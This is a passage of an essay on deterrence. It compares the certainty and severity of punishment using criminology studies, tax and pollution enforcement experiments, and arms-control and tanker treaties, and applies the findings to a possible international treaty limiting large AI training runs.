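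Offenders also learn from their own experience. The Pathways to Desistance study followed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after their convictions, and Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015) summarise its findings on deterrence in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*. In *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, Anwar and Loughran (2011) tested whether such offenders revise their beliefs in a Bayesian way, by combining an earlier estimate with new evidence. They found that someone who was arrested after committing one crime raised their perceived chance of being caught by 6.3 per cent, compared with someone who escaped arrest. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga found similar learning among high-risk youths in Denver.

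Anwar and Loughran also found that experienced offenders respond less to an arrest, as Bayesian learning predicts. Suppose someone has been arrested for two of their ten crimes, and so puts the risk at 20 per cent. If police arrest them for the next crime, the estimate rises to three in 11, or 27 per cent; if not, it falls to 18 per cent. After 100 crimes and 20 arrests, one more arrest raises the estimate only to 20.8 per cent.

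The same kind of learning may explain why police crackdowns on drunk driving and drug dealing tend to lose their effect while they are still under way. Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, reports the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's explanation that people overestimate the new risk at first and then correct themselves by trial and error. The perceived risk of being caught therefore seems to stay higher only if the actual risk has risen too.

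### Later years of a sentence

The extra years of a longer sentence come at the end, when an impatient person cares least about them. Economists describe impatience with a discount factor, δ, which is the weight a person gives to each year relative to the year before. If the first year in prison has a cost of 1 and every year is equally unpleasant, a sentence of s years has a total cost of

1 + δ + δ² + … + δˢ⁻¹ = (1 − δˢ)/(1 − δ)

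Doubling the sentence multiplies this cost by 1 + δˢ. Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated an average δ of 0.74 for prisoners released under the 2006 Italian pardon. The table compares this estimate with 0.95, which they describe as a more traditional value.

| Sentence | Cost if δ = 0.74 | Cost if δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.99 | 4.52 |
| 10 years | 3.66 | 8.03 |
| 20 years | 3.84 | 12.83 |

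For the typical Italian prisoner, doubling a ten-year sentence makes it only 5 per cent worse, while doubling the chance of receiving it doubles the expected penalty. If that chance is 10 per cent, an enforcer could match the effect of ten more years in prison by raising it to 10.5 per cent. Even an endless sentence would be only 3.85 times as bad for this person as one year in prison, and a ten-year sentence already reaches 95 per cent of that.

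The estimate is based on how reoffending varied with the length of the threatened sentence. Most of the deterrence came from the first few years. If the former prisoners had been patient, the later years should have deterred them nearly as much.

The same pattern could arise without impatience if the first year in prison is the worst. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, give an example in which the first year has a disutility, or badness to the offender, of 200, perhaps because of stigma and brutality, and each later year has a disutility of 10. With a 50 per cent chance of a ten-year sentence, the expected disutility is 145. Lengthening the sentence by 20 per cent, to twelve years, raises it to 155, while increasing the chance of prison by 20 per cent, to 60 per cent, raises it to 174. The opposite happens if prison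 becomes harder to bear over time. If disutility is the square of the number of years, the expected disutility starts at 50, and the longer sentence raises it to 72, while the higher chance raises it only to 60. Theory alone therefore does not show which change deters more, but the Italian results and the weak effects of very long sentences suggest that later years add less deterrence.

Offenders' impatience also weakens the case for rare, long sentences. Suppose a state imposes a five-year sentence for 20 per cent of burglaries. If it doubles the sentence, it can cut the chance of punishment only to 16.4 per cent without making burglary more attractive to the typical prisoner in the Italian study. Average prison time per burglary then rises from 1 year to 1.64 years, so the state saves a little on police and spends much more on prisons. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the longest possible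 sentence may not be the best if offenders discount the future more heavily than the state does.

Discounting explains much less when sentences are short. The French reform raised average time in prison from about 180 days to 280, or 56 per cent. Someone with a δ of 0.74 would still consider the longer term about 50 per cent worse, so ignorance better explains why there was no initial response. *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, an earlier version of Lee and McCrary's Florida study, attributed the small drop in offending at 18 to extreme impatience, short-sightedness or both. But Hjalmarsson's survey suggests that many young people barely noticed the change in punishment, which would also have led to a small drop.

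Acting on impulse is different from steadily giving less weight to later years. An impulsive person may commit a crime with hardly a thought for its consequences and regret it almost immediately. According to Loughran and colleagues, teenagers can reason about risk roughly as well as adults by age 15, but their self-control and resistance to peer pressure develop into young adulthood. Apel finds that perceived risk can influence behaviour less in emotionally or socially charged situations. A distant prison sentence probably has little influence at such moments, although a police officer nearby might still have some.

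### The cost of the arrest itself

Nagin suggests that certainty works better than severity partly because people who are arrested can lose their job, friends and reputation, whatever sentence follows. These informal penalties may be much larger than the legal one. Kirk Williams and Richard Hawkins called the deterrent effect of these informal penalties "fear of arrest".

Arrest brings informal losses as well as a penalty, and this explanation, unlike ignorance or impatience, applies fully to a calculating offender. Suppose the informal loss is K, the penalty is f and the probability of arrest is p. Ignoring any confiscated gain, the expected loss from offending is p(K + f). A one per cent rise in p increases that loss (K + f)/f times as much as a one per cent rise in f. If K is 150 and f is 50, it increases the loss four times as much. The formula has the same form as the one for a confiscated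 gain.

Some evidence comes from experiments in which police arrested people for domestic violence. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) reports that arrest reduced repeat violence in the first experiment, in Minneapolis, and in two replications, but not in three others. In Milwaukee, according to Loughran and colleagues, arrest seemed to deter people who were married and employed, while unmarried and unemployed people became more violent. This would make sense if informal costs matter, since married and employed people have more to lose, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

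How much the threat of prison adds to these informal penalties depends on when they begin. If an arrest is enough to make someone lose their job, making prison more likely after arrest adds little. If, as Polinsky and Shavell suggest, the stigma comes mainly from having been in prison at all, the likelihood of a prison sentence also matters, though its length still does not.

Durlauf and Nagin are less sure that stigma explains the advantage of certainty. In their model, stigma is weaker when more of the population is in prison, and both a higher chance of punishment and longer sentences can increase the prison population. The formula above omits this effect because it treats K as fixed. Nagin had already argued in 1998 that a criminal record cannot isolate people socially if many of their neighbours have one. Enforcement that relies on stigma could therefore become less effective as it reaches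 more people.

### Stopping the crime

Durlauf and Nagin give the example of a police car parked outside a liquor store. The car makes a robber's arrest almost certain, but it also makes the robber very unlikely to get away with any money.

Suppose a robbery gains 100, a robber who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty of 50, and the police car raises the chance of being caught from 10 to 90 per cent. The expected profit falls from 85 to −35, a drop of 120. Two-thirds of the drop, or 80, comes from the greater chance of losing the money. This is deterrence by denial, and it requires no punishment. The other 40 comes from the greater chance of the penalty. To make the robbery unprofitable without the police car, a legislature would have to raise the penalty from 50 to more than 900.

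A calculating robber who saw a police car outside a shop would look for an unguarded one or wait until the officers left. Much of a patrol's effect can come from denying him the opportunity to rob, so studies of visible patrols may overstate how much the prospect of detectives identifying him a month later would deter him.

Denial may not be the only way police reduce crime. Durlauf and Nagin describe a study of Cincinnati, where police made fewer arrests for minor offences after an officer shot an unarmed man and riots followed. Crime then rose substantially. This suggests that potential offenders may also respond to how actively police enforce the law, although the unrest could have affected crime in other ways.

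### How people weigh small and large chances

Under prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people do not weigh outcomes strictly by their probabilities. Durlauf and Nagin summarise evidence that many people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. As a result, a change in probability has the most influence when the probability starts near zero or near certainty.

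This weighting of probabilities can favour either more detection or heavier penalties. Suppose someone treats a 1 per cent chance as if it were 5 per cent, and a 2 per cent chance as if it were 7 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 then feels like an expected loss of 50. Doubling the chance raises this to 70, but doubling the penalty raises it to 100. For someone who uses the actual probabilities, either change raises the expected loss from 10 to 20. Near certainty, the comparison reverses. If the first person treats 98 per cent as 93 per cent, raising the chance to 100 per cent increases the perceived expected loss by about 7.5 per cent, while making the penalty 2 per cent heavier increases it by only 2 per cent.

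Durlauf and Nagin suggest that hot-spot policing works well because it starts from a low chance of arrest, where each additional percentage point has a large effect. In the example, the extra point adds 20 to the perceived loss instead of 10. This is consistent with the advantage of doubling the penalty, because doubling a very small chance adds very few percentage points.

The young offenders in the Pathways study seem to have ignored small chances of being caught. Among those who thought their risk was below 30 per cent, those who perceived a higher risk did not offend less. Between 30 and 90 per cent, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90 per cent it fell faster. If people ignore low risks, neither a heavier penalty nor a small increase in detection will deter them until the perceived risk reaches some threshold. But these results rely on offenders' own reports,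 and frequent offenders who escape arrest lower their estimates of the risk, so their low estimates may partly result from their offending.

Durlauf and Nagin also cite an experiment with electric shocks in which people gave too much weight to small chances of an unpleasant outcome. They knew of no body of research on how people close to committing a crime judge such chances, so it is unclear which pattern is more relevant to enforcement.

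Uncertainty about the risk of being caught may itself deter people. For crimes committed for money, Loughran and colleagues found that a low perceived risk deterred offenders more when they were less sure of it. They suggest that police move patrols unpredictably between places and types of crime, which might increase deterrence without more officers.

### Which explanations apply to governments

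None of these studies involved governments, so applying them to a state that plans for years to break a treaty takes some inference. Youth and impulse are unlikely to matter much in such a plan. The state would also know the written penalties, since its own diplomats would have helped negotiate them. It could still misjudge its chance of being caught. Unlike an experienced burglar, it would have few past violations to learn from, so being caught or succeeding just once could change its estimate considerably.

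Whether distant penalties would deter a government depends on who makes the decision. Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated a discount factor of 0.99 for highly educated prisoners. For anyone that patient, extending trade sanctions from ten years to 20 would make them about 90 per cent worse, compared with 5 per cent for someone much less patient. But a leader who expects to leave office in five years, and cares little about what happens afterwards, might ignore the second decade completely. It is also unclear how a government would weigh small risks, since its leaders could dismiss them or worry about them too much even if its analysts calculate them carefully.

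Informal consequences could matter as much to a calculating government as to a person. Allies might stop sharing technology with a state caught cheating, or refuse to sign other agreements with it, whatever penalty the treaty prescribed. If other states did impose these consequences, the certainty of being caught would matter more relative to the severity of the formal penalty.

Denial depends least on the violator's psychology. If inspectors find a secret project early and other states can stop it, the government behind it loses what it hoped to gain, no matter how patient or well informed its leaders are.

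## Experiments with laboratory subjects, taxpayers and regulated firms

Factory managers deciding whether to treat wastewater and taxpayers deciding what income to declare resemble a government considering a treaty violation more than most burglars do. They have time to plan and take advice, and they usually know roughly what they would gain and what they might have to pay. In a laboratory, researchers can tell participants the exact chance of being caught and the exact penalty, which nobody knows for burglary.

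### Equal expected fines in the laboratory

Police numbers and prison sentences rarely change in ways that leave the expected penalty the same. Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, deliberately kept it constant. In her experiment, 139 students at the University of Queensland each made 30 decisions about whether to comply with an imaginary regulation. Complying cost a fixed amount, while violating cost nothing unless an inspection followed and the student was fined. Students were paid for one decision, drawn at random at the end, and earned about A$30 each.

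The table shows the share of students who complied when compliance cost $5.

| Expected fine | Chance of inspection | Fine | Share who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 10% | $20 | 21% |
| $2 | 20% | $10 | 19% |
| $4 | 20% | $20 | 33% |
| $4 | 40% | $10 | 49% |
| $4 | 60% | $6.67 | 17% |
| $4 | 80% | $5 | 17% |
| $6 | 30% | $20 | 79% |
| $6 | 60% | $10 | 81% |
| $6 | 80% | $7.50 | 68% |

Results varied, but rare, heavy fines generally produced more compliance than frequent, light ones. Friesen made ten comparisons in which violating was profitable on average, including some with other compliance costs. As inspections became more likely and fines smaller, compliance fell significantly in six of the ten and rose significantly in one. On average in these rounds, raising the chance of inspection by one percentage point and cutting the fine to match made a student about 0.8 percentage points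 less likely to comply.

Becker's model predicts this for people who dislike risk. Friesen had first asked the students to choose between safer and riskier lotteries, and 83 per cent were risk-averse while 4 per cent liked risk. The students who chose more of the safe lotteries also complied more often.

The experiment also followed Becker in letting violators keep their gain. A student who was caught paid the fine but not the $5 compliance cost, so a $5 fine could not make violating worse than complying, however likely the inspection. If caught violators had also had to pay the $5, a 20 per cent chance of a $20 fine would have cost them an average of 0.2 × $25, or $5, the same amount they saved by violating. An 80 per cent chance of a $5 fine would have cost them 0.8 × $10, or $8. A risk-neutral student would then have complied under the frequent, light fine and been indifferent under the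 rare, heavy one.

The experiment also leaves out most of the other reasons certainty might matter more outside the laboratory. The students knew the penalties, paid them at once, and lost no job or friends if caught. Friesen's result shows that severity can influence cautious people more than certainty does when violators keep their gains and every detected violation leads to the stated fine. That doesn't contradict the studies of police and sentencing.

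Other kinds of people may respond differently. Friesen describes a 1995 experiment by Michael Block and Vernon Gerety, who had students and prisoners play a game about illegal price-fixing. The students responded more to the size of the fine and the prisoners more to the chance of detection. That would make sense if prisoners like risk, but Block and Gerety found no difference between the groups' attitudes to risk when they tested them with hypothetical choices.

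In 2015 Christoph Engel and Daniel Nagin reported an experiment that excluded impatience and stigma by design, to test attitudes to risk directly. Risk-averse participants responded more to severity, as the theory predicts. But those who liked risk responded more to certainty only when punishment was frequent and heavy enough to make the offence unprofitable on average. A taste for risk therefore explains at best part of certainty's advantage over severity in crime data. Experiments on cheating have not settled the question either, and Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) describe their results as mixed.

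The small stakes limit what any of these experiments can show about governments. A student could lose at most $20 in one of Friesen's rounds, and someone who is cautious with $20 may not be cautious about a military advantage. Professional experience does seem to matter somewhat. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, gave hypothetical enforcement scenarios to environmental managers, who make such decisions for a living, and found them equally sensitive to the size of a fine and its likelihood. However, the managers had nothing to lose by their answers.

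### Danish taxpayers and other people's records

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, who had real money at stake. Auditors thoroughly checked the 2006 incomes of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. Although the top income tax rate of 62 per cent gave people good reason to cheat, the audits found that taxpayers had hidden only about 1.8 per cent of total net income.

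Most taxpayers had little opportunity to evade. Employers, banks and other third parties reported about 95 per cent of net income directly to the tax authority, which could compare their figures with each person's return. People failed to declare 0.2 per cent of the positive income (earnings and other receipts, before deductions) that third parties had reported, but 15.8 per cent of the positive income that third parties had not reported. The roughly 5 per cent of net income without a third-party report accounted for 87 per cent of detected evasion.

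The self-employed report most of their own income, but some also have income that a third party reports, for example when a firm reports what it has paid a contractor. The evasion rate was 0.9 per cent on that income, compared with 11.6 per cent on self-employment income without a third-party record, which suggests that employees do not evade less simply because they are more honest. Personal and economic characteristics such as sex, marital status and home ownership explained about 2 per cent of the variation in who had misreported. The presence and size of self-reported income, along with a computer flag based largely on it, explained about 17 per cent.

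These records were not assigned at random, so the comparison cannot prove that they caused the difference. Some third parties also deduct tax before paying people, which itself makes evasion harder, but evasion was only 2.1 per cent on recorded income without such deductions. The audits probably understate the gap in evasion between recorded and unrecorded income, because auditors are more likely to miss evasion on unrecorded income.

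Before the following year's returns, the researchers sent letters to randomly selected taxpayers stating how likely an audit was. The letters raised self-reported income, and a higher stated chance had a larger effect. Having been audited the year before also raised it. Because the letters changed the perceived chance of an audit but not the penalty, their effect is unusually direct evidence that certainty deters. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the extra revenue from announcing high audit probabilities to this change in perceived risk.

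Independent records can raise the chance of being caught far more than audits do. Suppose someone could save 5,000 kroner by hiding wages, but would have to repay that and a penalty of another 5,000 if caught. With a 5 per cent chance of an audit, they would gain 4,500 kroner on average by hiding the wages. The authority would have to audit half of all such people every year to reduce this gain to zero. If employers' reports expose 95 per cent of hidden wages, the taxpayer would instead lose 4,500 kroner on average. Even without a penalty, the expected gain would be just 250 kroner because the authority would nearly always collect the tax, so much of the effect of independent records is deterrence by denial.

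Third-party records work only if the third party has no reason to help the violator. If an employer and a worker agree on cash wages, the tax authority has no record to check against the worker's return. The nearest equivalent in a compute treaty would be chip makers' sales records, which would be more useful for chips that a state buys from foreign companies than for chips from its own factories.

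### Fines on neighbouring mills

American pulp and paper mills have to report their own water pollution every month, so regulators learn of most violations without inspections. But mills don't know whether a penalty will follow. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, examined 217 large mills under 23 regulatory authorities between 1988 and 1996. They found 423 violations and 24 fines, about one fine for every 18 violations, and the average fine was $48,000.

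An additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that had not been fined responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. The effect on other mills fell to about 27 per cent in the second year. Formal warnings and orders that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect, even though regulators used them nearly twice as often as fines. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine.

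When the regulator fines one mill, the others see that it is willing to act and raise their estimate of the response probability, the chance that a detected violation leads to the threatened penalty. The maximum penalty they face doesn't change, so the effect of the fine on them isn't evidence that severity matters more than certainty. The response probability is the last step of certainty, and NIJ found no evidence that this step deters crime. The size of the fine also seems to have had a modest effect, as a 1 per cent larger fine went with a 0.11 per cent fall in violations.

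The two-thirds figure is imprecise because it rests on only 24 fines. It probably doesn't reflect bad spells that would have ended without a fine, because unusual runs of violations lasted no more than about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Shimshack and Ward also checked whether mills hid violations after seeing a neighbour fined, and found no significant difference between reports from months with and without an inspector on site. Mills also had a reason to report accurately, since misreporting could have sent employees to prison.

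In Shimshack and Ward's follow-up, *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2007), many mills that were already within their limits also cut their discharges further when regulators fined another mill. One explanation is that a mill wants a wider safety margin when an accidental breach becomes more expensive.

### More inspections in Gujarat

Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat could close a polluting factory, cut off its water and electricity, or make it install new equipment, but they had too few inspectors. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test what more inspections would achieve.

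Of the 960 factories in the trial, 481 received extra inspections and 479 were inspected as before, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials. Each factory in the first group was certain to be visited in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another visit in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which factories in the group received the extra visits.

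In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that factories in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but no more likely to suffer a costly penalty. Compliance rose only slightly, and average emissions did not fall significantly.

The penalties were missing partly because the regulator largely reserved expensive punishments for extreme polluters, such as factories emitting at least five times the legal limit, and the random visits rarely found more of them. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection in the treatment group cost a factory about half as much, on average, as one in the comparison group. Doubling the number of inspections while halving the expected cost of each would leave a factory with much the same reason to comply as before.

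When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues found that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator still had poor information about who was polluting, so better monitoring would have helped it target inspections.

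The Gujarat trial is therefore a good example of inspection failing when penalties do not follow, but it did not test whether punishing moderate violations or looking harder for serious ones would have fixed the problem. The result also limits the case for random inspection in the inspection game, where every violator who is inspected faces the same penalty. An authority that punishes only the worst violations has to send its inspectors where it suspects such violations.

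### Publicity as a penalty

Detection can bring bad publicity as well as fines and closures. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, began sending press releases to local media about serious violators, generally when the penalty exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to study the effect of publicity, since workplaces with penalties just above it probably differ little from those just below.

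After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. The American Economic Association's article about the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), compares this with an earlier estimate that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 per cent. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the improvement from one press release.

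The improvement occurred only where trade unions were strong. Workplaces in areas with weak unions should have improved as well if employers had simply learned from the news that OSHA was active. Johnson argues that bad publicity helps workers make demands, and that employers improve safety to avoid a costly dispute. Publicity, like detection, deterred violations only where someone could and would act on it. A treaty body that publishes evidence of cheating would likewise depend on other governments, companies or voters to punish the cheater.

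Even a regulator with legal authority over a public body can find it difficult to penalise. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared private firms with public bodies covered by the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. The public bodies violated these laws significantly more often and were less likely to be penalised when they did. Konisky and Teodoro suggest that the usual enforcement tools may be less effective against governments. A fine on a city's water supplier, for instance, may fall on its customers rather than on the officials who made the decision. These were local bodies within one country, whereas a treaty would have to penalise sovereign states.

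### Whether detection and penalties substitute for each other

Earnhart and Friesen (2023), in another article called *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, compared the effects of certainty and severity on water pollution from American chemical plants. They measured certainty by how often regulators imposed a financial sanction, rather than how often they inspected, and severity by the size of the sanction. When both were high, raising either reduced pollution, with certainty having the larger effect, but when both were low, increases in either were associated with more pollution.

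Earnhart and Friesen's 2014 draft, which covers 508 large plants from 1995 to 2001, offers an explanation for this odd result. Some managers comply partly because they think it is right, and a small financial threat may weaken that motive. Suppose obeying the law is worth $2,000 to a manager, and the regulator introduces an expected fine of $500. If the manager starts to see pollution as something with a price, and the value of obeying falls to $1,000, the total incentive to comply drops from $2,000 to $1,500. An expected fine of $10,000 would more than make up for the loss.

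The finding about weak enforcement is less secure than the one about strong enforcement. Regulators did not assign sanctions at random, and may have begun to impose them where pollution was already getting worse. The average plant also discharged only about a third of what its permit allowed, so more pollution did not necessarily mean more violations. But the draft's broader conclusion, that certainty and severity are complements, agrees with the earlier algebra, in which the expected penalty is their product.

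In the same multiplication, a rise in one number can make up for a fall in the other as long as both are well above zero and the enforcer can change one without affecting the other. Those conditions held for Friesen's students, because a computer applied whatever fine she had announced, but not for the Gujarat regulator. Suppose that more inspections raise the chance of detecting a violation from 20 to 40 per cent, but the share of detected violations that lead to a penalty falls from 10 to 5 per cent because the additional ones are minor. The chance of a penalty stays at 2 per cent. Doubling the legal maximum penalty would not help much either if factories expect the regulator to impose it as rarely as before.

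Detection can deter without a penalty only if it also takes away the gain. A Danish employee who hides wages that the employer has reported still has to pay the tax on them. But a Gujarati factory that received a citation had already saved money by not treating its waste, and without a penalty it kept that money.

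## What happens to states that are caught breaking treaties

In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that governments debating how to detect violations of a proposed nuclear test ban were neglecting how to respond to them. A state that expects inspectors to find its violation may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". The regulator in Gujarat had a similar problem, since its extra inspections rarely led to penalties. But unlike a factory, which can do little to change how its regulator responds, a state can prepare for years by finding a powerful ally or learning to live without foreign trade.

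*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, lists four consequences that a violator might fear: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation there would have been without the treaty, and measures that go beyond restoring it. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes how Iklé judged these consequences in his 1961 article. He expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought economic and political sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured state might drop the sanctions to protect policies it cared about more.

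He also thought that just restoring the military situation would deter very little, because a violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the terms used earlier, f is zero, since a violator who is caught loses the gain but faces no further penalty. If the gain is 100 and the chance of a response is 90 per cent, cheating still yields 10 on average. Restoration is enough only if the attempt itself is expensive. At the same odds, a secret programme that costs 20 to run would lose 10 on average.

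To deter other violators, the injured state has to do more than restore the balance. Iklé warned that this would mean spending more on defence and accepting a greater risk of an arms race. A potential violator might reasonably doubt that the injured state would do either.

### How a weak response undoes good monitoring

As in the river example, three steps determine the chance of a penalty:

effective certainty = detection × attribution × response

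The last term is the probability of a response. Suppose the parties to a treaty detect 90 per cent of violations, can prove who was responsible for 90 per cent of those, and respond to 20 per cent of the proven cases. Effective certainty is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16 per cent. Detecting 99 per cent of violations with better sensors would raise it only to about 18 per cent, while responding to 40 per cent of proven cases would raise it to about 32 per cent.

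If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 300, the break-even probability is 25 per cent. Effective certainty cannot exceed the response probability of 20 per cent, so even perfect detection and attribution would not deter a risk-neutral government in this example. The table shows how large the penalty must be to deter a violation with a gain of 100.

| Response probability | Penalty needed with perfect monitoring | Penalty needed if the parties detect and prove 81% of violations |
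|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 54 |
| 50% | 100 | 147 |
| 20% | 400 | 517 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 2,369 |

When the probability of a response is 20 per cent, perfecting monitoring cuts the necessary penalty by about a quarter, while raising that probability to 50 per cent cuts it by more than two-thirds.

The three probabilities, which the formula treats as separate, affect each other among states. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia (the "yellow rain" allegations). Later American accusations against other states also met with doubt. Some of this doubt was probably convenient, since a government that does not want to impose sanctions can dispute the evidence instead. Governments also care less about distant violations. Roberts observed in 2001 that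 Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments little in Iraq's.

### Do treaties need penalties?

The American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that penalties matter much less than this arithmetic implies, because few violations result from such a calculation. They assumed that states tend to keep their treaties, but admitted that nobody could prove it. They asked, for example, how one should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They still thought the assumption plausible, because states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials routinely follow established rules, and governments feel some obligation to keep their promises.

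When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change an economy. For example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, requires members to report how much of certain chemicals they use. Four years later, only about half had fully complied. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help, which a penalty would not have provided.

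Chayes and Chayes also consider some violations tolerable, much as police ignore drivers who slightly exceed the speed limit. They expect less tolerance in security treaties, where each side relies heavily on the other's compliance. They favour openness too, and argue elsewhere that a high chance of discovery deters deliberate violators even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit. This works only if discovery also takes away the gain, as with the wages that Danish employers report.

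Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may show only that most treaties require little. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise avoid signing treaties that they expect to break or cannot enforce, so a good record under easy treaties is weak evidence that they would comply with harder ones.

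"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) calls a treaty "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In the paper's model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them by the same amount. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a fixed number of periods. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. A 5 per cent cut needs the threat of two periods of punishment, and even the threat of permanent punishment can support a cut of no more than about 37 per cent.

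The limit exists partly because governments in the model discount the future by 5 per cent per period, which makes permanent punishment only about ten times as bad as two periods of it. Impatient offenders discount the later years of a long prison sentence in the same way. The model also assumes that punishment always follows cheating. If punishment were less certain, it would support only a shallower treaty.

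Downs and colleagues found several well-known treaties to be shallow. SALT I, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at what the two sides already had or were building. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. World trade rules, by contrast, became deeper and easier to enforce at the same time. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, authorises retaliation unless all members agree to reject it. In the formula above, this change raises the probability of a response but does not change the probability of detection.

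The evidence for Downs and colleagues' argument is mixed. The Soviet-American treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s required deep cuts in weapons, including a 40 per cent cut in nuclear warheads under one treaty, but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that these treaties may have required less change than they seem to, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was collapsing. That may be right, but it makes their claim harder to test, because it is difficult to establish what a state would have done without the treaty. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

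The argument by Downs and colleagues matters for AI because a treaty that stopped the largest training runs would be very deep. They also give a reason to expect its penalties to be too weak, which is that political leaders write the penalties they may later face. They argue that in trade, leaders deliberately keep penalties low enough that they can still break the rules when domestic pressure becomes strong.

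### Oil tankers

Tankers used to wash their empty cargo tanks with seawater and fill some of them with more seawater as ballast. Captains pumped the oily mixture into the sea before reaching port. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) puts the oil left in an average tanker at 400 tons per voyage, and the total for all tankers at a million tons or more a year.

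Treaties tried to stop this in two ways. From 1954 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge. A later treaty, MARPOL, limits discharges over a whole voyage to 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, or less than 7 tons for Mitchell's average tanker. Aircraft and patrol ships looked for discharges at sea, but only the country where the tanker was registered could prosecute many of them. Downs and colleagues, drawing on Mitchell's research, report that discharges between 1954 and 1978 were three to 30 times the legal limit.

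MARPOL also required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that ballast water never touched oil. This equipment added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Most shipping states objected, and the industry preferred discharge limits, which were cheaper to meet. Yet almost all tankers complied with the equipment rule.

Inspectors in any port could see whether a ship had the right tanks, so they could both detect a violation and identify the violator. They could also detain the ship immediately, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. One day's detention would not offset the $5 million saved by leaving out the tanks, but ports could hold a ship until it no longer threatened the environment, so the owner risked having a ship that could not trade.

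The tanker case counts against the view that violations mostly come from confusion or incapacity. Tanker operators had largely ignored a numerical limit on oil discharges, but owners paid for expensive equipment once ports could easily check for it and detain ships without it. The case does not show whether certainty or severity made the difference, because the equipment rule increased both. Mitchell adds in *Regime Design Matters* that the rule prevented violations as well as deterring them, since a captain whose ballast is clean has much less oil to dump.

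The National Academies estimate that crude oil tankers with separate ballast tanks or double hulls discharge only about 95 tonnes a year in total from washing their tanks, if they follow the rules. But illegal discharges from shipping as a whole continued, and an OECD report cites a study that put them at more than eight times the *Exxon Valdez* spill every year.

The success is hard to copy in a treaty between rival governments, because port officials can't detain a government. The violators here were mostly companies, and they had to bring their ships into ports where foreign officials had legal power over them.

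### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited Soviet and American defences against nuclear missiles. It required each side to place early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inside the country could help guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to Chayes and Chayes, it was 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory.

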